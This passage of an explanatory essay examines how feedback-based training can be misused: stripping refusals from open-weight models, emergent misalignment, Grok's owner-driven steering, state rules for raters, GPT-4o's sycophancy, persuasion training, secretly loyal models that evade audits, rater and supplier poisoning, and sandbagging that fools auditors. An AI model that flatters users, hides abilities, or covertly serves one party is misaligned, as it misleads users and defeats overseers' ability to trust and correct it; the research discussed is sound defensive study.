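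| Attacker | Cost of removing refusals | What the rest of the budget could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $500 | Nothing, using someone else's modified model | About 10 long runs |
| Criminal group with $50,000 | $4,400, or nothing if it can wait for a free version | About 1,000 long runs, or 15 practice targets |
| State with $10 million | $4,400 | About 1,600 practice targets and 2.5 million processor hours |

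For the hobbyist, the free model makes the biggest difference, since $500 couldn't have bought anything like it a few years ago. Running it can still be difficult, because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and its weights take up about 160 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary home graphics card can hold. The hobbyist can rent computers, but that costs money and leaves a record. Causing physical harm is harder still. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning in chemistry as open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge, but designing a toxic molecule is much easier than making one safely.

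The criminal group gains mostly from scale. It probably can't afford enough expert work to improve a model much, but it can run a free model against many targets and wait for the weakest to fail. It could also pay a skilled person to guide the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into a chain of attacks with 20 minutes of an expert's work and 8 hours of processing. The processing cost $20.40, and the expert's time would have cost $50 at $150 an hour, but the model probably still saved the expert many hours.

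Only the state can buy a lot of new ability. At $2 per processor hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures, half of the state's $10 million would buy about 17 times the computing that DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1. The state may also employ people who know about unpublished vulnerabilities, and it could build practice networks that resemble its real targets. Spending more may not bring proportional gains, because the state's best experts may already be busy with attacks or defence. The main benefit of a model to a state might be that it lets those experts do more.

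States may want help with tasks other than hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic tested models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development. The open-weight models generally scored below Anthropic's Mythos-class models but above its less capable Sonnet. They often scored well enough to cause concern. AISI warns that its comparison covers only cybersecurity, so the gap of four to seven months may not apply to these tasks.

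Defenders can use the same free models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but Hugging Face's trouble with its usual model during the July break-in supports their point. A hospital with no security staff would benefit less, since it might have nobody to run the model or install the patches.

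### Harmful training that spreads

An attacker who rewards a model for one kind of harm may also get other kinds. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Training the model on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers to a set of test questions from 0% to 40.7%, and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it was answering brought the share of misaligned answers down only to between 21% and 24%.

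Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect was broad but uneven across subjects. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. The harm therefore seems to depend on the starting model as well as on what the attacker rewards.

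Someone can reward a harmful goal as easily as a good one, but because of emergent misalignment, the resulting model may not pursue only that goal. This makes narrow harmful training more dangerous to the public and possibly less useful to the attacker. A criminal group that trains a model to deceive victims could end up with one that also gives the group bad financial advice or lies about whether an attack worked. The group might then have to pay for more training to make the model reliable again.

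The effect could also hurt honest developers. If raters often approve insecure code because they miss the flaws, training might damage more than the safety of the model's code. These experiments don't show that it would, because they used data chosen to be harmful, while ordinary training data mixes good and bad code.

It is also uncertain whether removing refusals has the same effect, because a model that helps a user do harm still does what the user asked, while one that writes insecure code for an unsuspecting user works against them. OpenAI's version of gpt-oss without refusals kept its scores on general tests, but tests of science knowledge don't measure whether a model has become less honest with its user.

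## Training a model to serve an owner, a state or a seller

The third premise of the dual-use argument is that some well-funded actors have reason to reward harm or a narrow interest. Criminal groups and hostile states have obvious reasons to want harm. An owner, a government or a seller may only want a model that takes their side but stays polite, capable and safe in most respects. Training such a model requires no practice targets or dangerous knowledge, so the shortage of experts that limited OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment may not protect against it.

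### Customisation and narrow steering

Every developer steers its models, in the sense of deliberately changing what they tend to say or do by changing what training rewards. A company that rewards short answers is steering. Three questions help to tell ordinary customisation from steering toward a narrow interest:

- Is the preference disclosed to the people who use the model?
- Does it work against them?
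- Would it survive if everyone knew about it?

| Case | Disclosed? | Works against the user? | Would survive public knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot that discusses only the bank's services | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| A national censorship rule | The rule is public, but its effect on a given answer usually isn't | Yes, if the user wants the banned information | Yes, if the state enforces it |
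| A hidden preference for one company's products | No | Often | Probably not |
| A covert loyalty to one person | No | Whenever their interests conflict | Probably not |

Customers using a bank's chatbot can see whose it is and can ask elsewhere. But the bank would be misusing the training if it rewarded the chatbot for recommending an expensive loan to people who qualified for a cheap one.

The censorship rule is harder to classify. It stays in force even when the public knows about it because the state can punish companies that break it, and users may have no legal alternative. This shows only that the steering doesn't depend on secrecy, not that anyone agreed to it. The most important question is whether the steering works against the user. The answers to the other two mainly show how well users can protect themselves.

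Users can hardly protect themselves from a small hidden preference. Suppose a travel assistant recommends each of two equally good hotels half the time, and its owner secretly adds 0.05 to the score of the one that pays a commission. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, this bonus raises that hotel's share of recommendations to 62%, by the formula from the refusal example. Each recommendation still looks reasonable. Even a tester who suspected the assistant of favoring that hotel would have to ask about 130 times for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

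### What xAI told Grok's raters

The best-documented case of an owner shaping feedback is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reports that xAI told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The article draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In the training document, xAI acknowledged that understanding social issues is important but called wokeness a breeding ground for bias. The sample prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

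Other instructions to tutors were more even-handed. According to CBS News, the documents said Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Tutors have to decide which debates those are, and the warning about wokeness is likely to influence their decision.

xAI's stated reason is accuracy. Musk accuses other companies of letting political correctness distort their models, and he promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", as Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* recounts. The same profile notes that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If raters challenge answers from only one side, the reward model will learn that side's errors in detail and few of the other's,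 even if every correction is right.

Grok is a mixed case on the three questions. xAI markets it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so users know the general direction, but the public learned of the raters' instructions only through leaked documents and employees. The steering doesn't obviously work against people who choose Grok for its politics, but it does work against someone who wants a neutral summary and doesn't know what the raters rewarded.

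The documents are good evidence of what xAI wanted, but they don't show how many labels the tutors produced, how much weight those labels had in training, or how much they changed the model's behavior.

### Changes made overnight

Several of Grok's best-known incidents followed changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a finished model at the start of each conversation. These incidents had little to do with raters. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters.

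In February 2025, users found that Grok 3 had instructions to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump, as VentureBeat reported in *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources that call Musk*. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek adds that the model's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. Users also noticed a milder shift. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told someone that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. One computer programmer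 traced the shift to the new prompt.

Musk also intervened in individual answers. When a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

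The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by comparing Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk has complained that Grok is too "woke", so the leftward shifts suggest he had only rough control over the result.

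Most of the changes came from simple edits to the prompt, which xAI uses because they are quick and cheap, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. xAI also sells businesses "Unprompted Grok", which lacks the public version's instructions. The Decoder notes that this version gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the tutors' ratings changed the underlying model less than the prompt changed its answers.

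These incidents are therefore strong evidence that an owner may want a model to share the owner's views, but weak evidence about feedback-based training. An owner who can edit the prompt doesn't need to pay for training. However, a preference is easier for outsiders to detect in a published prompt than in a change to what raters reward. xAI was publishing Grok's prompts by July, so outsiders could read the new instruction and connect it to the new behaviour.

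Grok 4 may be an exception. Soon after its release in July 2025, users found that it searched for Musk's posts before answering some political questions, even when nobody had asked for his opinion. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the developer Jeremy Howard and others reproduced the behaviour in new conversations, and that it seemed to come from fine-tuning or hidden instructions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody rewarded the model for consulting Musk, but it had learned which company built it and behaved as if its answers should match the owner's. xAI appears to have removed the behaviour through another change to the system prompt.

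### China's rules for raters

A government can steer models it doesn't own by telling developers what to train for. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid pornography, false information and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

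In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that extended these aims to labelling. It listed 31 kinds of safety risk and required developers to write labelling rules for each, train and test their raters, and have a reviewer approve every safety label. The document regulated feedback-based training directly, before the model reached the public.

It also required each developer to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set had to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer couldn't comply by making its model avoid politics and had to teach it acceptable political answers.

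The government says its requirements protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Most Western companies would also list some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Critics such as Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, see the political requirements as an extension of internet censorship. The government and its critics can both be right, because the same labelling rules cover fraud and criticism of the state.

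In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside the country. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between answers in Chinese and in English, so censored Chinese text in the training data is less likely to be the whole explanation. CAISI, an American government centre, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so independent results carry more weight on this question.

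None of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback-based training, because a developer can also remove text before training, filter answers afterwards or write a system prompt. Open-weight models are easier to study because a researcher can run them without the company's filters. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions it had avoided. Much of the steering must therefore have been in the model itself. Human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity used them to build a set of about 40,000 prompts. Perplexity could undo the steering at modest expense, with the list of topics as the main expert contribution.

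### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which the order contrasts with "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

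The order's stated reason is that people will increasingly depend on AI for information and that ideological training makes AI less reliable. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. Those images were inaccurate, and a buyer could reasonably want to avoid such errors.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue that the government is using its purchasing power to press its views on developers. The main objection is that the order defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas as the example of bias. A developer who wants federal contracts therefore has more reason to watch for progressive bias than for conservative bias, much like a Grok tutor told to look for wokeness.

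Under the order, a developer may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies to put the order's principles into contracts, obtain basic documents about each model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies may ask for more, such as details of later training or tests for bias.

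China's rules apply to services for the public, and companies can't opt out. The American order covers only what the government buys, so a company can decline the contract or supply a separate version. But training separate versions costs money, so a company might train one model that suits its largest customer. The order would then affect people who never use a government system. That effect would be hard to measure because American developers were already trying to reduce political bias for commercial reasons.

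### When users do the rating

Companies have a commercial motive to train models to please customers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests that could have stopped the release specifically measured sycophancy.

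A modest change in how rewards are weighted can have this effect. Suppose a model gives an honest answer half the time and a flattering one half the time. The main reward scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 0, while users' ratings do the opposite. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total score and β is 0.25, the formula from the refusal example gives an optimal flattery rate of 8%. If the ratings' share rises to 40%, the flattery rate rises to 31%, even though the main reward still counts for more.

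OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended to train a model that flattered users, but the reward favoured the company's interest in satisfied users over the users' interest in good advice. The reward also required no experts, because anyone can press a thumbs-up button, and the company collects the labels for free.

### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a seller or a campaign trains a model to win over an audience. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with eight billion parameters. They instructed the models to remain truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories.

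A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who chose between the messages and explained why. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's explanations. This is feedback-based training, even though it used no reward model.

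The table gives the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
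| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78. Training also made campaign statements more populist, with more talk of a "radical progressive left" attacking the Constitution.

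El and Zou's headline figures pair results from different training methods and models, which makes the trade-off look more regular than it is. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

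The absolute changes are also often small. Across the 1,024 products in the test, Llama produced about three more misleading pitches under text feedback, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss. Llama gained readers on the same task while becoming more accurate, so training a model to win readers doesn't have to make it more deceptive.

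Only one test of the gains used real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. This supports training a seller's model with simulated customers, which is far cheaper than paying real ones, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused the extra sales.

### Training a model to persuade

Political campaigns could directly reward a model for changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

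The researchers tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, open models imitated about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made them only 0.26 percentage points more persuasive, which could be chance. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. That added 2.3 points for the open models.

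The reward model raised the persuasion of a Llama model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive. Models that leading companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because the replies they wrote at each turn were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

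This is best-of-n sampling, so the reward model never changed the language model's parameters. A campaign could also use the same scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning. The trained model might persuade more people, or it might learn to produce replies that score well but don't persuade people.

A campaign could easily afford these labels. The 56,283 conversations averaged nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours in total, which would cost around £84,000 at an assumed £10 an hour. None of the participants had to be an expert, because each was the best judge of whether their own opinion had changed. The shortage of expertise that may make it hard for a developer to find people who can judge secure code therefore doesn't limit training for persuasion, since a campaign can recruit almost anyone.

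Persuasion training with the reward model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised that share by 4.9 points but didn't make the models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed, so outsiders couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible.

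Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims of any kind, and their accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade, because when the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A simple prompt to provide facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt to be persuasive, so, as with Grok, an actor can get much of the benefit without any training.

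### Against expert persuaders

A later comparison relied on prompts alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people in text conversations about British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The study also included 19 professional canvassers, ordinary survey workers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

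| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

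The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

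The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that the other party had lied. If a campaign trains a model on whether people change their minds, the training will therefore barely penalize false claims. To penalize them more, the campaign would have to choose to add a fact-checker.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. If a campaign held such conversations with 5% of voters, a lasting effect of 1.9 points would move average agreement with a policy by about 0.1 points, which may not change how people vote. The campaign could talk to people just before an election, before the effect fades, but it would first have to persuade them to spend a quarter of an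 hour arguing with a chatbot, and the study's participants were paid.

If rival campaigns can all buy the same model, some of their advantages may cancel out, but the company that supplies it keeps an advantage they lack. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that suppliers could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A supplier could do this openly through a policy, or quietly through the reward used in training.

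### Covert loyalty

The most serious form of narrow steering would be a model that secretly serves one person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such a model could help a small group seize control of a country.

1. Taking and holding power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do enough of their work to make that cooperation unnecessary.
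3. Whoever controls a model's training could make it loyal to them.
4. If the loyalty is secret, armies and governments may deploy a model that they would have rejected had they known.
5. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on.

The argument also applies to open loyalty. A head of state could order military systems that obey no one else. In a company, a chief executive or a small group of staff with access to the training might be in control.

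Lamerton and Roger (2026) have since tested a small part of the claim about training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they fine-tuned small open-weight models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Testers who didn't know which politician to look for couldn't detect the bias, although it was unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. The study used supervised fine-tuning on written examples, so it provides little evidence about what raters or a reward model could instil.

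The behaviour in that experiment is far from what a coup would need. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes such loyalties by when they are active and how the model acts on them. A narrow loyalty becomes active only on a particular trigger and leads to an action chosen in advance. A broad one is always active, and the model works out what would help the person it serves. The published experiment is near the narrow end. No public evidence shows that anyone has built a broad secret loyalty into a leading model, and the claims about replacing soldiers and passing loyalty to successors remain conjecture.

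*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) also describes a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions, which matches Grok 4's behaviour. Forethought defines a secret loyalty as both intentional and undisclosed. If xAI's explanation is correct, Grok 4's deference to Musk doesn't meet that definition, because it was undisclosed but not intentional. The case still shows that a company can release a model that defers to the company's owner without noticing the deference, or at least without telling anyone about it.

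An attacker who wanted a model to be broadly loyal would face some of the same difficulties as a developer training for safety. The model would have to serve its principal in situations that no training example covered. The attacker would need people who could keep a secret to label what serves the principal, and couldn't release the model for ordinary users to test. A mistake could also expose the whole project. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages for now, although they still have work to do. But the Center for AI Safety reports that attackers may have significant advantages, partly because they can plant harmful text on the internet and wait for developers to train on it. Which side has the advantage depends largely on whether the attacker is an outsider or already runs the training, and on how well audits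 for hidden aims work.

### Does every choice of feedback favour someone?

xAI could reply that it does openly what every other developer does without admitting it. Someone has to choose the raters, write their instructions and decide which answers are better. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that most major chatbots lean left in political tests. Researchers attribute this partly to the training data and partly to reinforcement methods that encourage "kind and fair" answers. Raters who reward kindness may not think of it as a political choice, but it can still have political effects.

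OpenAI disputes that its models have much political bias. A spokesperson told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. That figure comes from OpenAI's own tests and depends on how bias is defined in them. A test for loaded language, for example, could miss a neutrally worded answer that leaves out one side's best argument.

No set of raters is neutral on everything, but some choices are better than others. Some biases are easier to reduce than others, and training can help. CAIS reports that training models for political consistency is an effective way to make their answers inform users rather than manipulate them. A developer can also recruit raters who disagree with one another, publish their instructions and let outsiders compare the results.

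The three questions don't require neutrality either. A political party could train a chatbot to argue for its programme and put its name on the page. Voters would know to treat the answers as they would a party leaflet. If the party instead paid a company to build the same preference into a general assistant, the answers might be identical, but a voter who asked which party had the better tax plan would think the advice was impartial.

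## Who can change the feedback, and what can stop them

The fourth premise of the dual-use argument is that nothing outside the training method reliably stops someone from using it to make a model harmful or partisan. Many people handle feedback before it is used to train a model, and those at each stage could skew it in different ways.

| Stage | Who could bend the feedback | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
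| Guidelines for raters | The owner, senior staff or a government | Published rules, public input |
| Labels | An individual rater | Second opinions, test questions |
| Labelling supplier | Its owners, its staff or an intruder | Several suppliers, good security |
| Reward model and final training run | Engineers and executives | Shared sign-off, audits |
| Later training by others | Customers, or anyone if the weights are public | Closed weights, checks on customers, filtered training data |

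### The rules that raters follow

Whoever writes the guidelines can influence every label at once. Some developers publish the rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that they train their models to follow. Outsiders can then compare a model's conduct with the company's stated aims, but they can't see what the training rewarded. The Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. The rule gave critics a standard to hold the company to, but it didn't prevent the release.

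A published rule may not cover every model a company trains. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies to its general-access models but not to some models it trains for specialised uses. It directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. That refusal could help stop a rogue employee from misusing a finished model, but it would offer less protection if the company's leaders changed their minds, because they could train the next model on a different text.

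Developers can also let the public help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. This model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias. Public input suits the value questions in borderline requests, such as how much risk to accept to help defenders, but it can't replace the technical knowledge of an expert who knows that a program should check a server's name. Anthropic still ran the exercise, turned the votes into principles and decided what to do with the model.

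### One expert in five

Suppose five experts label equal shares of the comparisons on a narrow topic, such as attacks on one browser engine. Each of them controls 20% of the labels. One secretly favours a security company and always picks the answer that recommends its product. When two answers are otherwise equally good, the other four pick the one with the recommendation half the time, so it wins

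0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%

of the comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the recommendation about 0.41 higher. If the starting model recommends the product half the time and β is 0.5, the formula from the refusal example raises that to 69%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 98%. Among 1,000 raters, the same person would control 0.1% of the labels, and the rate would rise only to 50.5% even with β at 0.1.

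The biased expert has less influence when the right answer is clear. If the other four experts reject a bad answer 90% of the time and the biased expert always supports it, it still wins only 28% of its comparisons. The reward model will score the bad answer higher than it should, but still below the better one.

Scarcity makes the bias both powerful and hard to notice. On close calls, the honest experts agree with the biased expert half the time, which is also how often they agree with one another, so measuring agreement doesn't expose the bias. Someone could count how often each expert picks answers that name the product, but only if they already suspected that product. Pairs with known answers would catch a careless rater but probably miss a deliberately biased one, who can answer the clear cases honestly. The developer could hire an outside reviewer, but if only a few people understand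 the topic, the reviewer may have to come from the same small group.

Some ways of saving expert time concentrate this influence further. If one expert writes the rules and a model applies them, that expert shapes every label. But colleagues can read a page of rules far more easily than they can find a pattern in thousands of individual choices.

There is a large literature on contaminated training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes preference alignment, the stage that uses comparisons, among the training stages exposed to contamination.

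### The companies that supply the labels

Developers often buy labels from companies that recruit and manage raters, and one company may supply several rival laboratories. In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the largest of these suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta invested $14.3 billion and that Scale's chief executive was moving to Meta.

Other customers began to leave almost immediately. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. After news of the Meta deal, it planned to cut ties. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. OpenAI had decided months earlier to reduce its work with Scale. OpenAI's finance chief first said the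 company would keep Scale as one of many suppliers, but Fortune reported within days that OpenAI was phasing out the work.

Reuters reported that the customers worried Meta would learn about their research plans and see their unreleased products. The sources didn't allege that Meta would tamper with anyone's labels. The episode shows that customers can punish a supplier quickly when a conflict of interest is public and their contracts make it easy to leave. If a supplier's labels slightly favoured one customer's interests, the other customers would get no such warning.

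The customers who left Scale also had to get their labels elsewhere. One of Scale's competitors was Mercor, which advertised the cybersecurity labelling work described earlier. By 2026, its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April that year, Mercor confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

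The amount of data the intruders took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan called reports of leaked customer datasets unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that the breach may have exposed training methods and led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

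These accounts all concern stolen data, not altered labels. But an intruder who can read a database of labels may also be able to edit it, and one intrusion at a shared supplier could affect several developers. A digital signature on each label would expose later edits, but not a label that was deliberately wrong when it was signed.

Mercor's chief executive told Reuters that many laboratories wanted to hire labellers themselves to keep their data secure. Doing so prevents anyone from tampering with the feedback through a supplier. But it also means fewer outsiders know what the labellers are told to reward, so it helps less if the laboratory's own management is misdirecting the training.

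### Shared sign-off

An engineer at an AI developer can change the feedback without editing any labels, by leaving out part of the data or giving one reward more weight than another. A coding mistake once reversed GPT-2's reward, and someone could make a similar change on purpose.

The obvious protection is to require at least two people to approve any change to the training data, reward weights or code, and to keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 supports this idea. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review, and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review.

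But reviewers enforce company policy, whatever it is. The July instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims came from xAI itself, so a second approval would have been easy to get. Reviewers also have to understand what they approve, and in a narrow area of security, the only person able to judge a batch of labels may be the one who made it.

### Audits for hidden aims

An audit of the finished model might reveal that someone has distorted its training. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known biases in what reward models score highly, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it.

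According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Unlike the others, that team also had no access to the model's parameters and could only query it, so the experiment can't show how much each kind of access mattered.

The teams also had the advantage that there really was something hidden in the model they examined. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the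 models, they got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on one correctly answered test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Because it sometimes improved honest models too, it worked less well for identifying which models were sandbagging. Hidden loyalty is a different problem from hidden ability, because nobody can write a single correct answer that removes an unknown preference.

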